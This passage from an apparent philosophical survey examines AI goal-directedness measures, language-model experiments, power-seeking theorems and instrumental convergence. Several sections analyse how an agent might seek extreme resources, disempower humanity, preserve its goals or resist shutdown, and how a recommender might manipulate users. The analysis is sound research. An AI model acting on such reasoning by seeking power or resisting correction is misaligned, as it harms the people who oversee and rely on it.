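These scores equal her optimization power if every button is equally likely to be pressed by default. Adding seven useless buttons multiplies her score by four, although she presses the same button for the same reason. Dividing by the highest possible score doesn't help much, since her score would still rise from 37% to 70% of the maximum. Elson's criticism that average baselines depend on how we count the options seems to apply here too.

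MacDermott and colleagues reasonably reply that the score measures *evidence* that the agent is pursuing the goal rather than acting at random. A larger decision gives an agent more opportunity to provide such evidence. Someone who pressed buttons at random would succeed two in three times with three buttons, but only one in five times with ten, so Debbie's success with ten should persuade us more. But then "goal-directedness" is a slightly misleading name for the score, because the evidence that Debbie has a goal can increase while her pursuit of it stays the same.

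They also tested the measure on a simulated agent that crossed a grid of 40 squares beside a cliff, with wind that sometimes blew it towards the edge. With a single goal square, the best policy scored 37.8 (in natural logarithms). When they extended the goal to two, three and four squares, the score was 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 respectively, because doing well had become easier. When they used an algorithm to search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than its real one predicted its behaviour better.

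The same thing happens with Debbie. If utility can depend on the two circuits separately, the hypothesis that she wants to close only A's circuit predicts her behaviour perfectly. With three buttons, this hypothesis scores 1.58 bits, compared with 0.58 for the hypothesis that she wants to succeed. Yet there is no instrumental control incentive on A's circuit, since she could do just as well with B's.

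MacDermott and colleagues prove that if some intermediate variables account for the whole connection between a decision and a target, the agent appears at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. This makes it difficult to distinguish means from ends, but it helps anyone trying to detect long-term goals. An agent aiming for an outcome next week should also appear to be pursuing something tomorrow, so observers may be able to notice its goal-directedness early.

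### Tests on language models

A language model may do badly at a task because it lacks the ability, and not because it isn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model with what it could have done by making full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance given its abilities − random performance)

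This formula resembles the intention quotient, but it uses random behaviour in place of the worst policy and the best the model can do in place of the best policy available. Suppose towers built at random average 15 cm, and a model can build an 18 cm tower but builds a 17 cm one. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 2/3, even if a more capable model could reach 19 cm.

In one task designed by Everitt and colleagues, a model had to choose two blocks out of three, four or five and build the tallest tower it could. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy, with a typical error of 10%. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues used its errors in that test to simulate the towers it would have built if it had measured every block as well as it measured that one. In other tasks, the model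 had to work out how to make two towers of similar height, and then build them despite random disturbances and distracting text.

They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task. Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Motivational prompts helped only a little. Newer models have replaced all eight, so these scores are more useful for understanding how the measure works than for assessing current AI.

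The measure assumes that whatever a model can do in a small task, it can also do as part of a larger one. If planning a tower makes a model worse at measuring blocks, the measure will count a limit on its abilities as a lack of effort. But Everitt and colleagues found that low goal-directedness differed from the general decline in performance over long contexts, which is evidence against one version of this explanation.

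In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a model from OpenAI, to move through a grid to a goal square, and showed it the whole grid at every step. They generated ten grids for each of 30 combinations of grid size and wall density, and gave the model ten attempts at each grid. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

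When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. In another test, two equally short routes led to the goal, one with a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key in 67.3% of attempts. This is like Debbie's choice between A and B. Both routes were optimal, so someone who checked only whether each move was optimal would miss the model's tendency to go for keys.

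To find out whether the model's mistakes reflected a false picture of the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained a classifier to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. They conclude that an inaccurate picture of the world, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explains a substantial share of the failures. If so, the model resembles the person who drinks petrol because she thinks it is gin.

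This evidence is weaker than it first appears. There are only four possible moves, and often more than one is optimal, so some wrong moves would match the reconstructed grid by chance. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better overall than the reconstruction did, perhaps because the classifier located the goal only roughly. When Arghal and colleagues allowed for several possible positions, the reconstructions did better than the real grid, but this also makes more moves count as optimal.

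In both sets of experiments, the researchers gave the models their goals. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose their own goals. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept using the first solution they found or performed surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model varied little. A model could therefore be very good at pursuing the goals people give it without choosing goals as a person would.

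### Frames and observers

Several of these scores depend on how the researcher sets up the problem. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is unavoidable. The paper describes an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. An observer must make a choice before judging whether a system meets each condition, and these choices together form a reference frame.

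When a person uses a stick, we could draw the boundary around the person alone or include the stick. A broken thermostat that sets every room to 20° could have the goal of setting rooms to 20°, unless some principle excludes such goals. A policy that gives a fixed response to each observation is adaptive in the sense that its responses vary with the observation, but not in the sense that its rule changes.

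Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but once we choose one, there is a fact about how fast a train is going. Some frames are also more useful than others, and Abel and colleagues suggest we might choose between them by how well they help us predict or explain behaviour.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one argument, they imagine MacDermott's mouse in a grid without cheese. Every path is equally good, so wandering is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. They infer that on this measure, any agent is goal-directed towards things it can't influence. But every policy in this grid scores zero, which is the right result if the score measures evidence of goal-directedness, because nothing the mouse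 does there can show whether it wants cheese.

Their argument about how precisely we can specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want any cheese, this particular piece or just something to eat. When all these goals lead it to the same place, its behaviour doesn't distinguish between them. Experimenters can rule out some possibilities by replacing the cheese with something else, just as moving the coin in CoinRun showed that an agent was heading for the end of the level. But we can always divide goals more finely than any set of experiments does.

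Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would reveal its goals. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks don't encode goals directly. But this result may only show that raw weights are a bad place to look, since very different weights can produce the same behaviour.

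Defenders of a relative measure can accept many of these points. MacDermott and colleagues don't claim to have found a goal inside the mouse. On Dennett's view, attributing a goal is justified if it improves our predictions, which it can do to a greater or lesser degree. They see measuring by degree as an advantage over an earlier method that only sorted systems into agents and non-agents, and that could give different answers for the same mouse depending on how researchers labelled the variables.

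A measure can also be relative to a baseline without being a matter of opinion. We can find out how often Ana's switches open the door by themselves by leaving them alone a few hundred times and counting. Learning more about Ana needn't change her score, because the baseline depends on what the switches do without her. Two people who use different baselines will get different scores, but they are answering different questions.

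Rajcic and Søgaard accept these measures as useful tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. The choice of variables is especially important for safety. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be strongly goal-directed towards a variable that nobody thought to include, which would make its score misleadingly low.

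## Whether almost every goal favours gaining resources

Bostrom thinks his sand-counting AI would have a reason to survive and to gain as many resources as it could. This conclusion combines two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain means, such as survival and resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. If both are true, we could expect a very capable AI to compete with people for resources even if we knew almost nothing about its final goals.

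Sharadin sets out the argument in three steps:

1. A superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to pursue extreme levels of resources if, only if, and because doing so promotes one of its goals.
2. Doing so promotes its goals, almost whatever they are.
3. So it has an instrumental reason to pursue extreme levels of resources, almost whatever its goals are.

The first step applies the general link between promotion and instrumental reasons, which Sharadin accepts. The second seems plausible because resources such as energy have many uses, and an agent can trade whatever it doesn't need. Bostrom's conclusion has the same form as a much more comforting one that Schroeder hoped to establish about morality, which is that nearly any desire would give its owner a reason not to torture children.

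### Extreme rather than none, or rather than moderate

Sharadin holds that an action promotes a goal only in contrast with some alternative, so the second step is incomplete without a stated alternative to pursuing extreme resources.

If the alternative is pursuing no resources at all, the step is very plausible, but Sharadin thinks the conclusion is then harmless. He compares it to an argument about a man called Brett, who is more likely to get almost anything he wants if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison. This is no reason to fear Brett unless those are his only options. Similarly, an AI would be dangerous only if it had to choose between extreme resources and none, which would rarely happen. Sharadin suggests we could even prevent such a choice by guaranteeing every agent, including artificial ones, a basic income.

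If the alternative is pursuing moderate resources, the conclusion would be worrying, but Sharadin thinks the second step is then false for many goals. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. Someone who wants to be middle-class would be less likely to succeed with extreme wealth.

The basic income would help only if Sharadin is right about this second comparison. If extreme resources would serve an AI's goal better than a moderate income would, giving it that income won't stop it from seeking them.

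Sharadin also writes that the second comparison favours extreme resources only if a goal *requires* them. This is stricter than his own account of promotion, on which extreme resources need only make the goal more likely. Rhys doesn't need 400 raffle tickets to win a bike, but buying 400 rather than 50 still promotes his goal.

In a note, Sharadin reports a referee's suggestion that Elson's account of promotion undermines Bostrom's argument too, because pursuing extreme resources will rarely be an agent's best option. But on Elson's account, an action only has to do better than the worst available option, and pursuing extreme resources usually would. The second step and the conclusion are then probably true, but the conclusion isn't very alarming, because the agent would also have reasons of this kind to do nearly everything else.

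### What a maximizer would choose

An agent that maximises its chance of reaching a goal will pursue extreme resources if that gives it a better chance than every alternative, including pursuing moderate resources. We can't predict what the agent will do from one comparison, but we can by ranking all its options, without deciding which of them "promote" the goal. Comparing extreme resources with none then hardly matters, and the dispute is about how many goals favour extreme resources over moderate ones.

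More money could help even in the gum example. The price may have gone up, or the shop may have run out, in which case a millionaire could pay someone to bring gum from elsewhere. This makes only a tiny difference to the chance of getting gum, but a maximizer will still prefer a .9999 chance to a .99 chance if nothing else matters to it.

Sharadin gives a partial answer when he discusses other goals. He argues that having extreme resources may be useful, but *pursuing* them is difficult, and a failed attempt could be worse than any way of failing to get moderate resources. For example, he would be happy to have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them.

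We can put some made-up numbers on this. Suppose an agent has a .99 chance of getting gum with the dollar it has, and would have a .9999 chance with a million. Let q be the chance that an attempt to get the million succeeds, and let r be the agent's chance of getting gum if the attempt fails. The attempt is worthwhile if:

q × .9999 + (1 − q) × r > .99

If a failed attempt would reduce the chance of getting gum to .5, then q has to be above about .98. But if failure wouldn't reduce that chance, so that r is still .99, any chance of getting the million is enough.

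Becoming a little more certain of achieving a goal is a reason to gain resources when the attempt is safe and there is time to make it, but not always. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the example of an AI that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would delay the delivery.

A very capable AI might gain resources more safely than a person could. Gallow warns against assuming that costs fall as intelligence rises, because a cost is something the agent doesn't want, and we are supposed to know nothing about what it wants. That is a good point about costs such as effort or harm to others, which the agent may not mind. It applies less to the risk of failing at its own goal, which greater ability presumably reduces.

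Sharadin also suggests that these reasons are very weak, and defends this in a companion paper. The gum example supports him if the weight of a reason depends on how much an action raises the chance of success, as it does on Bedke's formula. Even a million gained with certainty and at no cost would raise that chance by only .0099. But a weak reason can still settle what an agent does if nothing opposes it, as when the agent cares only about gum. If the agent also cares about keeping its promises or not harming people, those concerns will usually outweigh a reason this weak.

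### Goals that come in amounts

Buying gum is a goal that an agent either achieves or doesn't. Bostrom's examples, such as calculating digits of pi, are usually open-ended, so more is always better. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* draws a similar distinction between wanting *enough* paper clips and wanting to maximise them. In some branches of AI, such as planning, a goal is usually a state of the world that the system either brings about or doesn't.

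Sharadin has two replies about open-ended goals. The first is that Bostrom hasn't shown that most of the goals a superintelligent agent might have are open-ended, as his argument requires. This criticism is fair, because the argument is supposed to work whatever the agent wants. It is less reassuring about particular systems, because designers often choose open-ended objectives. For example, the recommender in earlier sections gets more utility the more clicks it receives.

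In his second reply, he distinguishes having resources from pursuing them. Even if an agent could always use more resources, it doesn't follow that pursuing extreme levels makes the "satisfaction" of its goal more likely than pursuing moderate levels does. But it is unclear what would count as satisfying the goal of calculating as many digits as possible. We need a measure that depends on how many digits the agent calculates, such as expected utility or Sharadin and Dellsén's expected fit.

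Suppose that moderate resources would certainly let an AI calculate a million digits. If it pursues extreme resources instead, it has a 1% chance of calculating a trillion digits and a 99% chance of calculating none. The result depends on how much the extra digits matter:

| Option | Expected number of digits | Expected fit if a million digits have a fit of .9 and a trillion have a fit of .99 |
|---|---|---|
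| Pursue moderate resources | 1 million | .9 |
| Pursue extreme resources | 10 billion | .0099 |

If every digit counts equally, the AI should try to gain extreme resources even though the attempt will almost certainly fail. If a million digits are nearly as good as a trillion, it should settle for moderate resources. The danger of an open-ended goal therefore depends on how quickly the value of further success declines, and the difficulty of gaining extreme resources doesn't show that such goals are safe.

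Sharadin argues that the simpler fit account, which ignores probability, doesn't support Bostrom either. On that account, an action promotes a goal when it makes the world match the goal better. If an AI's goal is to count all the sand, gaining energy doesn't make the world match that goal any better. If someone who wants gum already has a million dollars, one more dollar doesn't make the world match their goal any better. Only a goal that was itself about resources would favour gaining them.

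This follows from the account, but it isn't strong evidence against Bostrom. The same account implied that someone who wants to drive to the State Fair doesn't promote that desire by filling an empty tank. An account that excludes so much ordinary preparation will also exclude gathering resources. Sharadin recognises that Bostrom could reply by reintroducing probability, but says this leads back to the choice between extreme, moderate and no resources. However, when we combine fit with probability, the second comparison can favour extreme resources, as it did in the first column of the table.

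### Counting the goals

Whether "almost every" goal favours extreme resources also depends on how we count goals. There are infinitely many, so a few examples of dangerous or harmless goals can't answer the question. Three formal treatments instead start from an assumption about which goals an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal should consider equally likely, then derive what agents with those goals would do.

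Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known of these "power-seeking theorems" in 2021. According to Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Turner and colleagues understand power as an agent's ability to reach valuable states in the future. They aim to show that, in a certain sense, most reward functions favour keeping options open. Their agents move between a finite set of states and collect a reward in each, and later rewards count for less.

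Suppose an agent can let itself be shut down, or stay on and then choose one of three rooms to remain in. It is very patient, so only the final state matters. Each of the 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four final states gives the agent a different goal. Being shut down gets the highest reward under 6 of these goals, so the agent stays on under the other 18. Three quarters of the goals favour staying on because it leads to three of the four final states.

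Gallow starts from a different way of drawing goals at random. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigns a number to each complete way the world might turn out, which measures how well it satisfies her desires. He assumes that:

- we expect every world to satisfy her equally well;
- each number is as likely to be a given amount above this average as the same amount below it; and
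- learning how much she likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes others.

He then proves that for any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. When there are more than two acts, though, she may be more likely to choose some than others. Suppose one act is certain to produce a particular outcome, and each of two others tosses a coin between two further outcomes. The value of a coin toss to her is the average of the values of its two outcomes, so it is less likely to be very high or very low. If the values she gives the outcomes all follow the same normal distribution, she has about a 37% chance of choosing the certain act and a 32% chance of choosing each of the others.

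Gallow calls this a bias towards leaving less to chance. The bias doesn't obviously favour gaining resources, and it may even count against improving one's own intelligence, since the results would be hard to predict.

He also finds a bias towards having more choices later. Suppose there are ten prizes, one a day, and Sia must take today's prize or wait. The first prize has a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so she has a 90% chance of waiting. But this bias can also favour the more dangerous option. In another example, she can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Pulling the trigger could lead to many more choices, so random desires tend to favour it.

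Readers raised two important objections to *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier draft by Gallow. One reader pointed out that when an agent makes a series of choices, Gallow's result about pairs applies to complete plans, whereas instrumental convergence is about how plans begin. Any two raffle tickets are equally likely to win, but if Rhys has 400 of the 500 tickets, he will probably win. Similarly, any two plans could be equally likely to be the better one, even though most of the best plans begin by improving the agent's technology. Gallow had earlier told this reader that there are more plans of this kind, but they also leave somewhat more to chance, and he didn't know which bias would be larger. The reader then proposed a case in which better technology makes each action more effective without adding any choices or uncertainty, so neither bias applies.

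The other objection was that an agent should value similar worlds similarly, which conflicts with Gallow's third assumption. Resources often give an agent more *varied* options, not just more of them. Suppose an agent can paint a wall in either of two nearly identical greens, or buy more paint and then choose between red and blue. If it values all four results independently, and doesn't mind buying paint, it has a ½ chance of buying some. But if it values both greens equally, it is effectively choosing among three colours, so it has a ⅔ chance of preferring red or blue and buying paint. Gallow's assumption therefore seems to understate the advantage of resources.

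Gallow is right, however, that a model should let the agent care about how it gets what it wants. An AI that enjoys calculating pi might not want to stop to gather computers. Many formal arguments, including Turner and colleagues' theorems, use what Gallow calls "small worlds", which leave out some information about the agent's choices. If resources give an agent every outcome it already had and some new ones, then no goal in a small world can count against getting them. Some goals will count against getting resources once the model also represents the effort and delay involved.

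### Power without a complete ranking

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to keep what is right about the power-seeking theorems while assuming less about the agent and its environment. He models agents as moving through decision trees, which contain choices, chance events and final outcomes. The agents can have any utility function over the final outcomes, not just one that adds up rewards over time. Roughly, he considers a goal convergent if an agent with randomly generated final goals would probably pursue it.

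Tarsney assumes that if we swap utilities between outcomes, the new utility function is exactly as likely as the old one. He also doesn't rule out any utility function in advance. Under these assumptions, he shows that power is a convergent goal to some degree on each of several definitions he proposes. For example, an agent that can choose any of three outcomes is never worse off than one that can choose only two of them, and is better off if its favourite is the third.

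But he also proves that power can't rank all of an agent's options. Suppose, for example, that an agent can have outcome a for certain or toss a coin between b and c. If a is its favourite, it takes a, and if a is its least favourite, it tosses the coin. Each of these cases occurs a third of the time. In the remaining third, a is in the middle, and the agent's choice depends on whether a is closer in value to its best outcome or its worst. If most goals have a middle outcome that is nearly as good as the best, the agent takes a about two thirds of the time. If most have one that is nearly as bad as the worst, it takes a about one third of the time. Tarsney's assumption about swapping utilities doesn't determine which is right. Gallow's assumptions imply that the chance of the agent taking a is exactly ½.

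The three treatments therefore measure convergence against different things:

| Treatment | What the agent values | Which goals count as equally likely | What the agent's choice is compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Rewards for states, added up over time | Those that assign the same rewards to states in a different order | Options that lead to fewer states |
| Gallow | Complete ways the world could turn out | Those with values as far above the average as others are below it | An equal chance of choosing every act |
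| Tarsney | Final outcomes | Those that swap the same utilities between outcomes | The agent's other options, where power can rank them |

Tarsney concludes that power is a convergent goal in some sense, but that this may not help much in predicting what an agent will do, except when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If one option would let an agent bring about any outcome it chose, no utility function ranks another option higher. This fits the example of the gum and the million dollars, where the attempt was worthwhile if it was safe enough. The argument for convergence is therefore stronger the better an agent's opportunities to gain power, and strongest for the agents Bostrom worries about.

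Treating an AI's goals as random draws is still doubtful. Another reader of Gallow's draft argued that the only non-arbitrary probabilities come from the training that produces actual systems. Using those probabilities would give better predictions, but it would require evidence about training, and Bostrom's argument was meant to work without such evidence. Gallow ends by calling for empirical work on which desires AI systems are likely to have.

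### From useful to dangerous

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that are often called instrumental convergence. The first is that certain things, such as power, would help a wide range of agents reach their goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. The third is that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the third implies catastrophe, and each claim is considerably harder to establish than the one before.

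Agents usually have several goals, which is one reason the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An agent with one open-ended goal may act on any reason to gain resources, however weak, but an agent with even moderate concern for people might need a very strong reason to disempower them.

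Some defenders of the third claim argue that AI systems will be misaligned, meaning that their goals will be undesirable to humans. Thorstad replies that most misalignment would be too slight to matter. An AI that valued people's drinking green tea a little too highly would be misaligned, but it would hardly threaten humanity. The argument works only if AI systems care far too little about whether they disempower people, or care so much about something else that it outweighs this concern.

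He thinks capable systems are less likely to have such extreme goals because they understand morality better. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because describing the right goal in a conversation is different from pursuing it when another course of action would earn a higher score.

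An argument about risk may not have to establish as much as Thorstad demands. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply to a critic that instrumental convergence only has to make an AI less likely to be aligned. Tarsney similarly says that if agents tend to pursue power by default, designers shouldn't be extremely confident before deployment that they have trained the tendency out. He doesn't commit to the whole argument for catastrophe, because he is unsure whether training it out will be hard.

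### Whether an agent should keep its goal

Bostrom also thinks agents will tend to preserve their final goals. If the sand counter stops caring about sand, it will stop counting, so the change would be bad by the standard of its present goal. Goal preservation looks like the most plausible case of instrumental convergence, because it seems to apply to almost any goal that takes time to achieve.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Instrumental convergence concerns only means-rationality. They argue that abandoning a goal doesn't make an agent fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

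Suppose the sand counter will lose its goal overnight unless it presses a button on Monday. It counts all day Monday without pressing the button, then does nothing on Tuesday. It isn't failing to pursue its goal on Tuesday, because it no longer has that goal.

The obvious reply is that the mistake happens on Monday, when the counter still wants the sand counted and pressing the button is a necessary means to that. Southan and colleagues could answer that by the time the count fails, the counter no longer has any goal that the failure frustrates. But someone who intends to go to Alaska and throws away her only ticket is already incoherent, even if she won't miss the flight until next week.

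The instrumental requirement discussed earlier helps show what each side gets right. Way argued that rationality requires people either to intend the necessary means or to give up the end. The counter satisfies this requirement if it drops its goal at the moment it decides not to press the button, but not if it still intends to count all the sand while knowingly letting that goal disappear. So an agent can coherently abandon a goal, but it can't coherently plan to keep pursuing one while refusing to preserve it.

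However, Bostrom only needs the counter to have a reason to press the button, and doesn't need preserving a goal to be a strict requirement. Pressing the button makes a complete count more likely than leaving it alone does, so a theory of promotion can give the counter a reason to keep its goal even if it could drop the goal without being irrational.

A maximizer's choice depends on how its utility function treats the future. If the function measures how much sand gets counted over all time, the counter will press the button, because otherwise nobody will count the sand on Tuesday. If it instead scores each day by whatever goal the counter has that day, the counter might exchange its goal for an easier one. Bostrom's prediction assumes the first kind of function, and Gallow's and Tarsney's models use it too.

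Gallow finds that an agent tends to preserve its desires even when they are random. In his example, Sia can keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or change them so that she will certainly choose a. She may also care whether her desires change, so there are three possible results: keeping her desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, or changing them and getting a. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she has a ⅔ chance of keeping her desires.

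Such an agent might resist being shut down by people who wanted to change its desires. Gallow cautions that it wouldn't necessarily try to eliminate those people, since people who threaten its desires in one way may help satisfy them in another.

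## Whether counterexamples about reasons count against technical definitions

Debbie can get what she wants by pressing either of two buttons, yet there is no instrumental control incentive on the circuit behind either one. Philosophers object to the necessity account of promotion because it gives much the same verdict. But they want to explain what people have reason to do, whereas Everitt and colleagues want to predict what AI systems will do. We therefore need an argument that a counterexample to one kind of definition is also a counterexample to the other. It might go like this:

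1. Researchers who write the technical definitions aim to capture what serves an agent's goal.
2. Promotion is the relation between a goal and whatever serves it.
3. So a case that refutes an account of promotion also refutes any technical definition with the same structure.
4. Debbie's case refutes the necessity account, and the definition of an instrumental control incentive has the same structure.
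5. So Debbie's case refutes that definition.

Step 4 is only roughly true. The necessity account concerns actions and whether an agent can reach a goal at all, while an incentive attaches to a variable and concerns doing as well as possible. This difference doesn't matter in Debbie's case, because both buttons get her the best possible result. The earlier steps are more doubtful.

### Whales and soft diamonds

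Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, distinguishes definitions that report how people already use a word from definitions that stipulate a use. A counterexample can show that a report is false. But a wedding ring is not a counterexample to David Hilbert's definition of a mathematical "ring", because he was giving the word a new use. If the definition of "instrumental control incentive" is also a stipulation, Debbie's case might show that it isn't useful, but not that it is false.

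Researchers choose familiar words like "incentive" and "intention" for a reason, so most technical definitions are closer to what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication than to pure stipulation. Explication means replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one for some theoretical purpose. Carnap thought the new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (useful for stating general laws, for example) and, if possible, simple. These are all matters of degree, so a concept can have several good explications.

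Carnap's example is the everyday concept of a fish, which once included whales. Biologists replaced it with a concept that excludes them. Whales had been clear cases of fish, but this was no objection to the new concept, because the new concept let biologists state more general truths. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, argue that similarity and fruitfulness conflict, since we can learn something from a new concept only if it differs from the old one. If they are right, we should expect a good technical definition to conflict with some of our judgments about reasons, and step 3 doesn't follow from steps 1 and 2.

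An explication can still fail. Brun points out that a new concept's purpose determines how similar it must be to the old one. Botanists count aubergines as berries and exclude strawberries, a classification that wouldn't be useful in cooking. Some conditions may also apply whatever the purpose. For example, any definition of hardness that made diamonds soft would fail.

Whether Debbie's circuit is like a whale or a soft diamond depends on the purpose of the definition. If the purpose is to find variables that every optimal policy uses, leaving out A's circuit is correct, because Debbie can do just as well without it. Such omissions are much more worrying if the definition is meant to warn designers about what a system might manipulate, since a recommender can show everyone addictive posts without having an instrumental control incentive on users' temptation.

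Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. According to *D. Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, Carnap replied that many such problems arise only because ordinary language is imprecise. Brun thinks Strawson has a point when we want to understand the ordinary concept itself. Philosophers who study promotion usually do want that, so even a definition that worked perfectly for engineers wouldn't settle their dispute.

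Carnap's work on evidence also suggests that some counterexamples result from running two concepts together. When scientists say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, they may mean either of two things:

- H is likely given E: p(H | E) > some threshold
- E makes H more likely: p(H | E) > p(H)

Carl Hempel showed that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap argued that this happens because some of the assumptions are about one concept of confirmation and some are about another.

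The second formula has the same form as the probability-raising account of promotion, with evidence in place of an action and a hypothesis in place of a goal. Perhaps "promotes" is ambiguous too. Julie brings about her success by pressing her button, but pressing it doesn't make her success more likely, because Black would have stepped in otherwise. If people sometimes use "promotes" to mean "brings about" and sometimes to mean "makes more likely", an intuition about the first meaning doesn't refute a definition of the second.

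### What the definitions are for

According to *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), incentive analysis predicts an agent's behaviour "(imperfectly)" by assuming that it is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. A reason favours an action whether or not anyone performs it, so perhaps we should judge incentive analysis by how well it predicts behaviour, and ignore what philosophers think Debbie has reason to do.

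Forecasts can succeed while leaving out much of what seems relevant. Dutilh Novaes and Reck describe a 1954 review by the psychologist Paul Meehl, which compared experts with simple formulas. In one typical study, counsellors predicted students' first-year grades after a 45-minute interview. They could also see the students' school grades, several aptitude tests and a personal statement. A formula that used only the school grades and one test was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors. The formula ignored students' reasons for working hard, but that would have been a poor objection to it.

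If we treat incentives as forecasts, Debbie's case still shows that we must be careful about what they forecast. If we take the lack of an incentive on A's circuit to mean that Debbie won't use that circuit, we will be wrong half the time when she chooses between A and B at random. If we take it to mean only that some optimal policy doesn't depend on A's circuit, the claim is true, but we learn little from it about what she will do.

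Some researchers also claim more for their definitions than predictive success. Ward and colleagues present their definition of intention as an account of the reasons for which an agent acts, and use examples to argue that it captures the common-sense concept. They reject Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition partly because it gives the wrong answer about viewers who fall asleep, so they can't object in principle when others use counterexamples against their own definition.

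However, a counterexample must concern the same kind of reason as the definition it is meant to test. Ward and colleagues are concerned with motivating reasons, but most of the cases about promotion concern normative ones. Someone who mistakes petrol for gin and mixes it with tonic intends to make a gin and tonic, although mixing them does nothing to promote that goal. Step 1 therefore fails for definitions of intention. The student who studies for good grades and a job is a fairer test, because that case is about what she intends.

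Other papers move between technical and ordinary terms more casually. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) distinguishes two "reasons the agent wants to intervene" on a variable: to control it directly and to gain information. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) attributes a preference to any classifier that artificially gives one class twice as much weight as another. Doubling the weight on tumours will make a classifier of medical scans report more of them, but it would be odd to infer that the classifier prefers patients to have tumours.

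*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), which applies Carnap's criteria to definitions of intelligence, warns that words such as "learn well" may mean different things for people and AI systems. It recommends words for behaviour that functions similarly in both. Such words are difficult to find for intention. Cano Córdoba reports that a well-known textbook on multiagent systems calls the search for a formal definition of intention "the road to hell", and that there is still no consensus on one.

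The choice of words matters most when someone has to decide whether a system is safe. Everitt and colleagues ask how to build a recommender that maximises clicks "without manipulating the user's opinions", which they explain as having no instrumental control incentive on those opinions. This wording does little harm in their example, because their redesign removes the path from those opinions to the agent's utility. But if a designer keeps the path, calculates from the full model that there is no incentive, and concludes that the system won't manipulate anyone, that conclusion can be false, as the recommender with addictive posts shows.

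### Rare cases and useful errors

Debbie's two buttons are equally good, and an exact tie may seem too unusual to matter. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that lets us work out an approximate causal model of an agent's environment from its choices, if we know the agent's utility function and the agent does nearly as well as possible under a wide range of interventions. The theorem holds for "almost all" causal influence diagrams. The exceptions include exact ties like Debbie's, which have zero probability if we draw a model's numbers at random from a continuous range.

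Mathematicians often ignore such exceptions, but designers sometimes shouldn't. In a grid, for instance, several routes to a goal often have the same length. Arghal and colleagues used two such routes to show that a language model tended to pick up useless keys.

Near ties cause much the same problem. Suppose a post that matches the user's taste always gets a click, and an addictive post gets one 99% of the time. Matching is then the only optimal policy, and there is no incentive on temptation, because a user who sees a matching post will click whether tempted or not. But a recommender that showed everyone addictive posts would lose only 1% of its clicks, and training that stopped slightly short of the optimum could easily produce such a system.

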